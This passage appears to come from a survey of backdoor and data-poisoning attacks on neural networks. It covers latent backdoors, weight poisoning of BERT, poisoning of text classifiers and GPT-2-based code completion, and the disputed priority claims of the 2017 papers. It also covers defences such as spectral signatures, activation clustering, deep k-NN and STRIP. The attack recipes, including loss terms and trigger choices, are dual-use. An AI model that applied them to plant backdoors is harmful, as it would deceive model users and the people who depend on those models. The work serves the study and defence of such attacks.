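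Krum worked against the simpler attack, but it also rejected updates from honest participants. When Wang and colleagues gave ten of these participants correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them. A defence that rejects unusual updates can therefore exclude honest people whose data are unusual, even though learning from varied data is a main reason to use federated learning.

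Wang and colleagues also argued that backdoors are unavoidable in a network that adversarial examples can fool. They proved that, under certain conditions, a small change to one layer's weights can make the network treat a chosen set of unaltered inputs as if they were adversarial examples, without changing its outputs on the other data. The proof requires that layer to have at least as many neurons as there are examples, which means at least 50,000 for the CIFAR-10 training set. It therefore shows that large networks can contain backdoors, but it doesn't cover every network used in practice.

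Later tests suggest that how well clipping works depends on the task. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reported that clipping reduced a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% on CIFAR-10, and that adding noise and using a stricter limit reduced it to 16%. On Reddit comments, clipping left success rates of 60% to 70%. In *FTA* (2023), clipping weakened earlier attacks on three image datasets, but a new attack with flexible triggers evaded all eight defences tested.

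Researchers are still developing attacks. *DOPA* (2025) describes one that needs only a single participant and tests it against clipping, noise and several newer defences. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) presents backdoor attacks on systems that use differential privacy, which formally limits how much any one participant's data can influence the result. Clipping remains a useful defence against one very large update, but an attacker can spread the damage over many smaller ones.

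### Backdoors that wait for a new class

When Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored traffic-sign network to Swedish signs, the attacker's target label disappeared along with the old classes. In *Regula Sub-rosa*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019) designed a backdoor for a class that the published model doesn't yet have. They called it a latent backdoor because it has no effect until a user adds that class.

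Suppose the attacker expects a company to adapt a celebrity-recognition network to its employees, and wants other people to pass as one particular employee. The attacker first adds that person to a copy of the network as a temporary class. They then design a small square trigger that makes any face produce features similar to the employee's in one of the network's inner layers. Next, they adjust the weights to reduce

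$$\ell(y, F_\theta(x)) + \lambda\, D\big(F_\theta^{K}(x_\Delta), \phi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on image $x$ with its correct label $y$. In the second term, $x_\Delta$ is the same image with the trigger, and $F_\theta^K$ gives its features at layer $K$. $D$ measures the distance between those features and $\phi$, which represents the employee's typical features. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Finally, the attacker restores the original output layer, which removes the employee from the list of classes.

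The company later adds its employees and trains the last layers on clean photographs. The network learns to connect the target employee's features with that employee's name. The trigger produces nearly the same features, so the network now gives that name to images containing the trigger too. The attacker never needs access to the company's data or training.

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. In the table, "several images" means 45 to 50 pictures of the target class, except in the iris task, where it means three. The last two columns compare the clean accuracy of networks adapted from a backdoored model with that of networks adapted from an untouched one.

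| Task | Success with several images | Success with one image | Accuracy, backdoored | Accuracy, untouched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Yao and colleagues described the accuracies as comparable, but the face network lost 5.6 points, which a careful user might notice. In a more realistic test, they used five images of the target's irises, cropped from photographs found online, and the attack succeeded 90.8% of the time. They also planted backdoors for nine politicians in one network, imagining that one might later become president. The success rate was about 60%, compared with nearly 100% when the network had backdoors for three or fewer politicians.

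The attack depends on the user leaving the early layers unchanged. When the researchers put the backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers and then retrained an earlier layer as well, the success rate fell to zero. But a user with few photographs has good reason not to retrain many layers, because doing so lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The model's publisher, who in this case is the attacker, also usually recommends which layers to keep unchanged.

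Language models removed even that protection for the attacker, since users commonly retrain all the weights. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, looked for backdoors that would survive this in BERT, a language model from Google. They started from the effect of one retraining step on the backdoor. If $L_P$ is the loss on triggered sentences, $L_{FT}$ is the loss on the user's task and $\eta$ is now the size of the training step, then $L_P$ changes by approximately

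$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P^\top \nabla L_{FT}$$

If the gradients of the backdoor and fine-tuning losses are (1, 2) and (3, −2), their inner product is −1, so a fine-tuning step of size 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore added a penalty for negative inner products when they trained the poisoned weights. The attacker can estimate $L_{FT}$ from a similar public dataset, without the user's data.

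They also used the fact that BERT represents each word as a list of numbers, and that retraining barely changes the numbers for words missing from the user's data. They chose rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, and replaced each trigger's numbers with the average for ten words typical of the target class, such as "great" for positive reviews. After a user retrained the model to classify film reviews, inserting a trigger made the model classify every negative test review as positive. Its accuracy on reviews without triggers was 92.3%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary model.

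Simply training BERT on triggered examples also worked every time when the attacker had the user's dataset. The new method helped more when the attacker had only reviews from the film site IMDb, raising the success rate from 14.5% to 100%. It was less reliable on spam, succeeding 57.8% of the time even with the user's dataset, perhaps because spam contains so many other clues. Larger training steps during retraining also reduced the success rate on film reviews to 65%, but clean accuracy fell to 90.1%.

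### Triggers made of words

Attackers can also poison text without publishing a model. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), Dai and Chen attacked an LSTM, a network that reads a text in order and carries information forward from earlier words. They inserted a trigger sentence, such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend", at random positions in negative film reviews and labelled the reviews positive. With 100 poisoned reviews, equal to 1% of the training data, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary reviews changed by less than two percentage points.

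Inserting the trigger sentence at random positions sometimes split another sentence, which could make the poisoned reviews look odd. But it trained the network to respond to the trigger anywhere, so the attacker could later put it where it read naturally. The attack was still vulnerable to a defender who suspected the trigger sentence and searched the training data for it.

In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) made poisons that don't contain the trigger. They wanted the model to classify any sentence about "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. They labelled negative sentences about the film as positive, then replaced words until none from the title remained, which produced poisons such as "J flows brilliant is great". To choose each replacement, they simulated one training step and calculated which word would bring the model closest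 to the wrong answer. MetaPoison had used a similar calculation to adjust the pixels of images gradually, but words have to be replaced whole.

Wallace and colleagues added 50 such examples to a dataset of 67,439, or about 0.07%. The retrained model then classified 49% of 100 negative test sentences about the film as positive, while ordinary accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. When the poisons included the film's title, the success rate was 100%. Hiding the trigger roughly halved the success rate, and the poisons were still strange enough that a person reading them might object. The method also worked less well on models that write text. With 150 poisons, nearly 20% of the passages a model generated about the "Apple iPhone" were negative.

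A poisoned code model can cause harm when a programmer accepts its suggestion. In *You Autocomplete Me*, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) attacked code-completion programs, including one based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An attacker could add a few files to the public code used for training, or retrain the model on those files directly. Either method made the model more likely to suggest insecure code in situations the attacker had chosen. The attacker could also limit the effect to one project or developer by using distinctive features of the target's files as the trigger. Existing defences against poisoning were largely ineffective.

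In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take, and one action can affect many later ones. Dai and Chen describe an attack by Yang and colleagues on one such program that used an LSTM to remember earlier events. Showing the trigger once could make the program follow a completely different strategy afterwards. The attacker needed full control of training.

### Backdoors as proof of ownership

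A backdoor can also serve a network's owner as a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies whose model it is. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi et al., 2018), the owner trains the network to give chosen labels to a secret set of images and to classify other images normally. If someone copies the network, the owner can submit the secret images to the copy and check whether it gives the same labels.

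If the owner picks labels at random from ten classes, an unrelated network has about a one-in-ten chance of matching each label and about a one in 10<sup>20</sup> chance of matching 20 of them, assuming the matches are independent. The owner must also show that they chose the images and labels before the dispute, since anyone could query a network and then present its answers as a watermark. They can do this with a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that they can open later but can't alter.

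A backdoor used as a watermark has to survive retraining and attempts to remove it, since someone who steals the network may try either. A good method for cleaning maliciously backdoored models could also help the thief remove the watermark. *Removing Backdoor-Based Watermarks in Neural Networks with Limited Data* (2020) studied removal by a thief with only a small amount of data.

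## Who claimed to be first, and at what

Several groups that studied backdoors and poisoning in 2017 and 2018 claimed to be the first to do something. Nearly all of these claims are too broad unless they are limited to, for example, a weaker attacker or a different way of training.

The order of the papers also depends on which version counts. Gu and colleagues posted BadNets as a preprint in August 2017, presented a four-page version at a NIPS 2017 workshop that had no formal proceedings, and published the journal version in 2019. BadNets is the earliest of the 2017 backdoor papers with a known month if first preprints are compared, but it comes fourth by formal publication, after Ji and colleagues' paper and *Neural Trojans*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2017, and *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, which followed in February 2018. Chen and colleagues' paper remained a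 preprint.

*Trojaning Attack* is the hardest to date, because the technical report in which Liu and colleagues at Purdue first described it gives only the year, 2017. The report's number, 17-002, suggests it was the department's second that year, but doesn't show when it came out. Chen and colleagues cited it in December 2017, so it existed by then.

Two more papers belong in the comparison. Geigel (2013) described a "neural network Trojan" four years before the others. In *PoTrojan*, Zou, Shi and colleagues (2018) hid a Trojan in extra neurons. The table lists the main claims to be first or new.

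| Claimed by | Wording | Qualifier | Work that limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, conference paper, 2017 | "for the first time" | Harmful ready-made modules from third parties | The BadNets preprint, which also attacked users of downloaded networks |
| Chen and colleagues, preprint, December 2017 | "a new type of attacks, called backdoor attacks" | None | BadNets, both Trojan papers of 2017, and Geigel |
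| Chen and colleagues, same preprint | "the first one to show the feasibility of backdoor poisoning attacks" | An attacker who knows neither model nor training data and adds few examples | None of the other 2017 backdoor papers assumed so weak an attacker |
| Chen and colleagues, same preprint | "physically implementable backdoors without touching the training process" | The attacker only adds data | The stop sign in the BadNets preprint |
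| Zou and colleagues, preprint, February 2018 | "for the first time in the literature" | Added neurons, with no retraining of the original network | A design with added parts that Gu and colleagues had sketched and rejected |
| Shafahi and colleagues, 2018 | "for the first time to our knowledge" | Correct labels, with every layer retrained | Koh and Liang (2017), last layer only; Suciu and colleagues (2018), with control of training batches |
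| Gu and colleagues, journal version, 2019 | "the first real-world demonstration of a BadNet attack" | A physical traffic sign | Chen and colleagues' real glasses, December 2017 |
| Gu and colleagues, same version | "for the first time" | A triggered backdoor that survives transfer learning | Ji and colleagues' altered feature extractors; the Purdue group's age network |

### Geigel's Trojan of 2013

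Geigel's attacker trained a network on a compromised dataset and modified the program that ran it. The weights held a malicious payload alongside the data for the network's ordinary task. When the network received a specific input, the program interpreted the hidden data as the payload. Geigel built one version with a basic network and another with a network that had connections for processing sequences. Geigel tested the attack with a synthetic payload and an existing binary program, and also discussed how to detect it.

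Geigel's attack resembles later backdoors in that the attacker corrupts the training data, the network appears to work normally, and a chosen input triggers the hidden behaviour. But his attack runs malicious software on the victim's computer, whereas the attackers of 2017 wanted a wrong classification. It also needs modified code, so someone who could only contribute training images or swap a file of weights could not carry it out.

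Later authors seldom credit Geigel. Neither the preprint by Chen and colleagues, which has 74 references, nor *Neural Trojans*, which has 27, cites the 2013 paper. In 2018, however, *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* cited it alongside the two Trojan papers of 2017, and Zou and colleagues discussed earlier work whose description matches it, with malicious sequences in the training data and altered program code.

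The omissions probably have several causes. The paper appeared in a computer-security journal, and readers could easily mistake it for a new way to smuggle malware rather than an attack on learning. It also came out before developers routinely built systems from downloaded networks. Vocabulary alone can't explain the neglect, since *Neural Trojans* used almost the same name.

### The claims about 2017

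Ji and colleagues compared ready-made machine learning modules to shared software libraries. Security researchers had long studied the danger of reusing other people's code, particularly after Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. Ji and colleagues wrote that little was known about the same danger in machine learning, and claimed to be the first to demonstrate it.

The BadNets preprint covers much of the same ground, since it describes an attack on a user who adapts a downloaded network and examines the site that distributed such networks. The date on Ji and colleagues' paper omits the month, so it is impossible to say who finished first. An important difference is that the BadNets trigger only lowered the adapted network's accuracy, while Ji and colleagues could force a chosen answer, although only for an input they had selected in advance.

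Chen and colleagues' claim to introduce "a new type of attacks" is harder to defend, because they also refer to "recently proposed Trojan attacks", meaning BadNets and the Purdue work. In their review of earlier research, they describe both, along with *Neural Trojans* and Muñoz-González and colleagues' paper on back-gradient poisoning, as "concurrent and independent". This is plausible, since the BadNets preprint appeared only four months before theirs, and they had to photograph volunteers and run many experiments. They do not cite Ji and colleagues' paper, even though its title includes "Backdoor Attacks".

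Their narrower claims are better supported. An outsider could in principle have added the BadNets images to someone else's training data, but Gu and colleagues had not shown that the attack would work with only a few dozen images and no control over training.

"Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning" also acknowledges that BadNets had begun to consider physical triggers, which confirms that the stop-sign experiment was public by December 2017. Its claim to be first with physical backdoors therefore holds only for attacks made "without touching the training process".

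Gu and colleagues made more modest claims in 2017 than in 2019. In the abstract, introduction and literature review of their 2017 preprint, they did not claim to be first. They named a paper by Shen and colleagues as the closest to their own. In that paper, an attacker who poisoned 10% of the data that a system collected from many users could make it misclassify a target class 99% of the time. Testing on a validation set would have revealed the damage, so Gu and colleagues presented their contribution as an attack that such a test would miss.

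The journal version added two claims. The claim about a physical demonstration is stated both broadly and for traffic signs only. Chen and colleagues had already fooled a network with real glasses by 2019, so the broad version is true only if the claim is dated from the preprint.

Gu and colleagues wrote that "Liu et al." had studied only fully outsourced training, not transfer learning. Their mention of "trojaning" suggests that this included the Purdue paper. If so, the statement is inaccurate, because the Purdue group had also tested transfer learning with its age-recognition network.

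### Extra neurons and correctly labelled poisons

Zou and colleagues added neurons to a trained network without changing its existing weights. They demonstrated this on a tiny network that converts four binary digits into a number from 0 to 15. The added neuron sums the four digits and becomes active only if the sum is 4, which happens for 1111 and no other input. It then subtracts 1 from the output. For 1111, the original network gave 14.922, which rounds to the correct 15, and the altered one gave 13.922. The other 15 outputs did not change.

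In a larger network, the added neuron takes a weighted sum of the activations in the layer before it:

$$A_T = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_{i=1}^{p} \omega_i A_i = \sum_{i=1}^{p} \omega_i a_i, \quad \text{and } A_T = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $A_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ for the current input, $a_i$ is its activation for the attacker's chosen picture, $\omega_i$ is the weight of the connection to the added neuron, and $p$ is the number of neurons in the previous layer. The added neuron activates only when the two sums match exactly. This makes accidental activation very unlikely, but it may also make the attack fragile, since resizing the chosen picture or compressing its file would probably change the sum. Zou and colleagues tested the method on the image classifiers AlexNet and VGG16.

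Gu and colleagues had rejected a design with added parts because the customer in their scenario would notice them. Zou and colleagues assumed a customer who buys a finished model as compiled code or a chip and can't look inside. They wrote that their method doesn't modify the existing architecture, which is true only in the sense that the original neurons stay in place. Their claim to be first is reasonable because the qualifier "neuron-level" narrows it.

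In *Poison Frogs* (2018), Shafahi and colleagues described clean-label attacks as a new type of attack, but only the name was new. They wrote in the same list of contributions that Koh and Liang had demonstrated a similar attack, and Newsome, Karp and Song had poisoned a worm detector with correctly labelled samples in 2006.

The narrow claim concerns networks in which the victim retrains every layer. Koh and Liang had retrained only the last layer. Suciu and colleagues came closer, and two of them, Octavian Suciu and Tudor Dumitraș, also co-wrote *Poison Frogs*. According to Shafahi and colleagues, that earlier attack needed poisons to fill at least 12.5% of every batch, the small group of examples used for one training step. Their own experiment used batches of 128 images, so 12.5% would have been 16 poisons per batch. They used 50 poisons, or roughly one for every eight batches.

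The claim is compatible with the one *MetaPoison* made two years later about networks trained from random weights, because the model Shafahi and colleagues attacked had started from a trained network.

### Why several groups had the same idea

Deep networks had become expensive to train. Gu and colleagues noted that two days before the NIPS 2017 deadline, the hourly price of an Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors reached $144, the maximum allowed. A researcher or company without such machines could pay somebody else to train a network or download a finished one. Downloading was already common. Liu and colleagues at Purdue reported in their conference slides that Mozilla's speech-recognition model, DeepSpeech, had more than 16,000 downloads in two months, and pointed out that users had no way to validate such models.

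*Neural Trojans*, by Liu and colleagues at Maryland, applied an idea from chip design, where companies buy circuit designs from outside suppliers. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a circuit that takes effect only under rare conditions, so ordinary tests tend to miss it. Liu and colleagues saw that a purchased neural network could hide something similar. They also took inspiration from watermarking.

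They thought the neural version would be harder to find than the one in chips. Chip engineers may be able to compare a suspect chip with a "golden" one known to be clean, but the buyer of a network has no clean copy. An occasional mistake is also weak evidence of tampering, because even a clean network makes some.

The backdoor attack required little new technique. Researchers had been poisoning training data for more than a decade, and it takes only a few lines of code to stamp a pattern on images and change their labels. Once outsourced training became common, several groups could easily have arrived at the idea independently.

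### "Backdoor" and "Trojan"

Researchers used the word "backdoor" in different ways. Chen and colleagues took it from software, where it means hidden code that lets an attacker in, for example with a secret password, so they called the trigger a "key". Ji and colleagues used it for the pair of a chosen input and the class the attacker wants for it. Shafahi and colleagues wrote that their unaltered target gained a "backdoor" into the wrong class, although their attack has no trigger.

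"Trojan" was more common among researchers who worked on malware or hardware. This difference in vocabulary probably made it harder for groups to find each other's work. *Neural Trojans* appeared two months after the BadNets preprint and doesn't cite it, though the preprint may also have been too recent to notice.

The meanings of "Trojan" and "backdoor" soon merged. Chen and colleagues called BadNets a Trojan attack, and in 2019 Gu and colleagues wrote of "backdooring (or 'trojaning')". Liu, the first author of the Purdue paper, later used both names for the same attack in *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*. Hardware researchers kept their own term, "neural Trojan". *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (2023) defines neural Trojans as "backdoors in neural networks" and gives the example of a face-recognition system that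 a particular pair of sunglasses can fool, much as in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

### How later authors assigned credit

Many later papers name BadNets alone as the origin of backdoor attacks. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, credit four works from 2017: BadNets, *Neural Trojans*, and the papers by Chen and colleagues and by Ji and colleagues. They leave out *Trojaning Attack*, apparently because they list it only under its 2018 conference date. But they cite the 2019 journal version of BadNets, so they date BadNets by its preprint and *Trojaning Attack* by its formal publication. They do not cite Geigel among their 142 references.

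*A Survey on Neural Trojans* (2020) credits "Liu et al." in 2017 with being first. Two papers fit that name, one from Purdue and one from Maryland, titled *Neural Trojans*. The survey almost certainly means the Maryland paper, with which it shares authors and a university. It describes an attacker who mixes a few malicious samples into the training data to embed "hidden functionality", which matches *Neural Trojans*, whereas the Purdue attack retrained a finished network without its original data. Elsewhere, "Liu et al. (2017)" could refer to either paper, so readers have to check the reference list.

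Li and colleagues called *Backdoor Learning*, released in July 2020, the first comprehensive survey. Another large survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* by Gao and colleagues, appeared within days of it. The Maryland survey had come out earlier that year but was only seven pages long, so the claim by Li and colleagues holds only if a survey that short doesn't count as comprehensive.

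### Which claims survive

Geigel published a version of the general idea of hiding triggered behaviour in a neural network in 2013, so no 2017 paper was the first to propose it. The BadNets preprint is the earliest firmly dated work on a trigger that makes an otherwise accurate deep network misclassify images, though the undated Purdue report could be older. With the same caveat, the BadNets preprint also appears to be the first work to use a physical traffic sign, and probably the first on triggered backdoors and transfer learning.

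Chen and colleagues have the best claim to being first with an attack in which an outsider adds only a few images to the training data, and with the physical version of that attack. Whether Ji and colleagues were first to attack through third-party modules can't be settled without the month their paper appeared. Zou and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues each made a narrow claim to be first, and both claims hold. Shafahi and colleagues' claim matters more because it concerns an attacker who can't choose labels and a victim who retrains the whole network.

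## Finding poisoned data and triggered inputs

Two of the 2017 backdoor papers also tested defences. In *Neural Trojans*, the buyer of a network could stop most attacks, but with some loss of accuracy or some false alarms. None of the defences Chen and colleagues tested stopped their attacks on face recognition.

### The defences of 2017

Liu and colleagues at Maryland hid a response to printed 4s in networks that read handwritten digits. One of their defences checked each image before it reached the network. Because a defender has no examples of the trigger, the group trained ten simple classifiers, one for each handwritten digit, and rejected any image that none of the ten accepted. With decision trees, which classify by a series of rules, the check caught 99.8% of the printed 4s but also rejected 12.2% of the handwritten digits. With support vector machines, it caught only 72.6% of the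 printed 4s and rejected 13.4% of the handwritten digits.

They also retrained the network on clean digits, hoping to overwrite the hidden function. After retraining on 12,000 images, a fifth as many as in the original training, 94.1% of printed 4s no longer produced the attacker's label. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell by about two percentage points, the same drop as in a network without a Trojan. A buyer who retrains as a precaution therefore loses this accuracy even when the supplier was honest.

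For buyers who can't change the network, Liu and colleagues put an autoencoder in front of it, which compresses each image and then rebuilds it. They trained the autoencoder only on handwritten digits, so it rebuilt those well but distorted the printed digits used as triggers. This disabled 90.2% of the triggers and lowered the average accuracy of the Trojaned networks by 2.4 points, to 95.4%. The method needs neither labels nor access to the network's weights.

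All three experiments gave the defender a lot of clean data, and the decision trees and the autoencoder each used 60,000 images. Someone with 60,000 labelled digits could simply train their own network. The printed 4s were also easy to detect, and a small sticker in an ordinary photograph would probably be harder to catch this way.

Chen and colleagues described three of their attempts at a defence as "failing". They first considered counting the images of each person, because the attack adds pictures under one name. But the clean dataset already had far more pictures of some people than of others. Next they calculated the average of all the training images and deleted the 5% that differed most from it, about 30,000 of 600,000. None of the deleted images was poisoned, because a face with faint glasses still has fairly ordinary pixel values.

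The last attempt was the test described earlier, which trained only the final layer of a network on the poisoned data after training the other layers on 2.6 million clean photographs. This helped against only some triggers. The Hello Kitty trigger, for example, now needed 1,154 images for a success rate of 92.7%, but real glasses worked about as well as they had without the clean data.

### Two groups under one label

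Comparing pixels had failed, so researchers turned to feature space. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) reasoned that a backdoored network must represent the trigger strongly, because the trigger alone is enough to decide the label. Poisoned images might therefore differ from clean ones in the network's features even when their pixels look ordinary. They used this idea to develop a method for cleaning a training set.

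The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the features of every training example. For each class, the defender then finds the average of the features and the direction in which they vary most. Each example gets an outlier score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here $R(x_i)$ is the list of features for example $x_i$, $\hat{R}$ is the average for its class, and $v$ is a unit vector in the direction of greatest variation. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest.

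Suppose a network has two features and the class "bird" has five training images. Four are real birds, at (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 2) and (0, −2). The fifth is an airplane with a trigger, at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0). The squared horizontal distances from the average add up to 20 and the squared vertical distances to 10, so $v$ is horizontal. Each bird scores 1 and the airplane scores 16, so the airplane is easy to find.

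If the airplane is at (2.5, 0) instead, the average is (0.5, 0). The squared horizontal distances now add up to 5, while the vertical ones still add up to 10, so $v$ is vertical. The airplane scores 0 and the birds score 1 or 4, so the defender would delete real birds and keep the poison.

The method therefore depends on a large gap between the two groups. Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate them, apart from a small share of each, if

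$$\|\mu_D - \mu_W\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the clean and poisoned examples, $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within either group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class. If 10% of the class is poisoned, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart. If only 1% is, they must be about 24.5σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work with smaller gaps.

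Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, using a coloured pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. In 9 of the 16 runs they highlighted, one round of deletion removed every poisoned image. In the worst run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining after the deletion reduced the share of triggered images given the target label from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. The method also worked when they merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class, which made the clean images more varied. It failed when they applied it directly to pixels.

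The defender must have the training set, train the network twice and know an upper limit on the number of poisons, but doesn't need any clean data. The method deletes 1.5 times that limit from every class, since the defender doesn't know which class is the target. With a limit of 500 and ten classes, it deletes 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. Even so, clean accuracy stayed between about 92% and 93%.

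The same month, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), led by a different Chen, looked for the two groups more directly in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. They also trained a network on the suspect data, then condensed the activations of its last hidden layer to ten numbers per example. They split each class in two with k-means, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats the last two steps.

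K-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The researchers tried three tests:

- Size: clean classes split fairly evenly, or 70 to 30 at worst. When 15% of a class was poisoned, one cluster usually held about 15% of the images.
- Silhouette score: this measures how well two clusters fit the data. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but for a class of warning signs it was 0.09 with or without poison.
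- Reclassification: the defender trains a new network without one cluster and uses it to classify the images left out. Clean images mostly get the label they already have, while poisoned ones mostly get their true class.

Reclassification worked best, though it requires training another network. Each cluster's score was the number of images that kept their label divided by the number assigned to the most common other class. Clean clusters scored at least 3.5, and poisoned ones scored at most 0.13.

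On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs, or on film reviews in which the trigger was the signature "travelerthehorse". However, the researchers poisoned at least 15% of the target class in the traffic-sign tests, because they couldn't plant a backdoor with 10% or less. The tests therefore show little about attacks that use only a few images.

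A defender who knows which images are poisoned can correct their labels and continue training instead of starting again. On a dataset of digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected images, while training from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset.

Like spectral signatures, clustering assumes that the network represents a stop sign with a sticker differently from a real speed-limit sign, even though it gives both the same label. Guo and colleagues note that poisoned and clean examples are harder to separate when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10 images. Clean-label poisons can remove the difference altogether. When Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, they specified which class was poisoned and set the defence to flag 135 of the 800 images. It found none of the 100 poisons for most pairs of classes, and about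 half for the best pair.

### Comparing each label with its neighbours

Triggerless clean-label poisons have no common trigger to identify them, but feature collision and the convex polytope attack both place them near the target in feature space. A poisoned frog image meant to make the network misclassify an airplane therefore ends up surrounded by airplane images.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, proposed deleting any training example whose label is not the most common one among its $k$ nearest neighbours in feature space. With five poisons labelled as frogs and $k = 10$, each poison has at most four others among its neighbours. If the other six neighbours are airplanes, airplane is the most common label and the defender deletes the poison. In general, $k$ should be more than twice the number of poisons. The defender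 doesn't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ between one and two times the size of the largest class.

They compared this with simpler ways of deleting suspicious images. All the poisons came from attacks that had succeeded without a defence.

| Defence | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images lost | Convex-polytope poisons removed | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
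| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class support vector machine | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random deletion | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

Every attack failed after deep k-NN filtered the data. Accuracy was 74.6% in the feature-collision tests, which used a small network, and 93.9% in the other tests.

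The defender needs trustworthy features as well as the training data. In both experiments, the network had already learned its features from clean images, and the poisons appeared only in the data for the final stage of training. The defense therefore suits transfer learning, but someone who trains a network from scratch on suspect data starts without such features.

The method also needs enough genuine images of the target's class to outvote the poisons. Its success rate dropped when that class had less than about 70% as many images as the other classes, but duplicating the class's images solved the problem. *Bullseye Polytope* (2020) reports that poisons usually passed the check when they outnumbered the images in the target's class. In one test, the defence stopped the attack completely only with a $k$ above 150, which meant deleting more than 70 images, 45 of them clean. Peri and colleagues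 acknowledged that the defence may be less effective against poisons that don't cluster around the target, such as MetaPoison's.

### Testing inputs while the model is in use

A customer who never sees the poisoned data can still look for the attack in the model's inputs, because the attacker eventually has to submit one with the trigger.

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) detects triggered inputs by blending each input with other images and checking whether the model's prediction changes. A good trigger produces the target label on any image, so it should still do so after blending. Suppose the target label is 7. If the defender blends a clean 8 separately with pictures of a 5, a 3 and a 0, the prediction changes from one blend to the next, but if the 8 carries the trigger, the model predicts 7 each time.

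STRIP makes $N$ blended copies of each input and calculates their average entropy, a measure of how uncertain the predictions are:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

Here $M$ is the number of classes and $y_{n,i}$ is the probability the network gives to class $i$ for the $n$-th copy. The entropy is 0 when a prediction puts all the probability on one class, 1 when it divides the probability equally between two classes, and 2 when it divides it equally among four. STRIP flags any input whose average entropy is below a threshold.

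The formula averages the uncertainty of the separate predictions and ignores whether they agree, so it doesn't measure quite what the example with the 8 suggests. If a network confidently chose a different digit for each blend of a clean image, the image would also score 0 and STRIP would flag it. The method works because blending usually makes a network less certain about clean images.

The defender sets the threshold by measuring the entropy of clean inputs and deciding how many false alarms to accept. The defender needs a small set of clean images and the model's output probabilities, but not its weights or training data.

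Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger, with 100 blends per image. On CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, STRIP missed no triggered images, even with the threshold set for a 0.5% false-alarm rate. With a small square trigger on handwritten digits, it missed 1.85% of triggered images at a 1% false-alarm rate and 0.75% at a 3% rate. The 1.85% figure contradicts the paper's statement that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%.

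The size of the trigger made little difference to STRIP, which made no errors when a Hello Kitty picture at 70% transparency covered the whole image. It also made no errors when the network had ten triggers for the same label. On the traffic-sign network, ten blends were enough and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 milliseconds for an ordinary prediction.

STRIP works only if the trigger is effective on every kind of image. Gao and colleagues also trained a network in which the trigger was meant to work on only seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Triggered images then tended to have lower entropy than clean ones, but a defender without examples of triggered images would struggle to choose a threshold. The researchers concluded that STRIP appeared ineffective against such triggers. Triggers made for one particular image, like those of Nguyen and Tran, are even further from meeting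 STRIP's requirement.

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) looks for the trigger itself. It uses the network's gradients to produce a heatmap of the parts of the image that most influenced the prediction. On a face with a trigger patch, the heatmap may cover both the patch and the face. SentiNet therefore also checks which other classes the network recognises in sections of the image, and removes the areas that support them from the heatmap.

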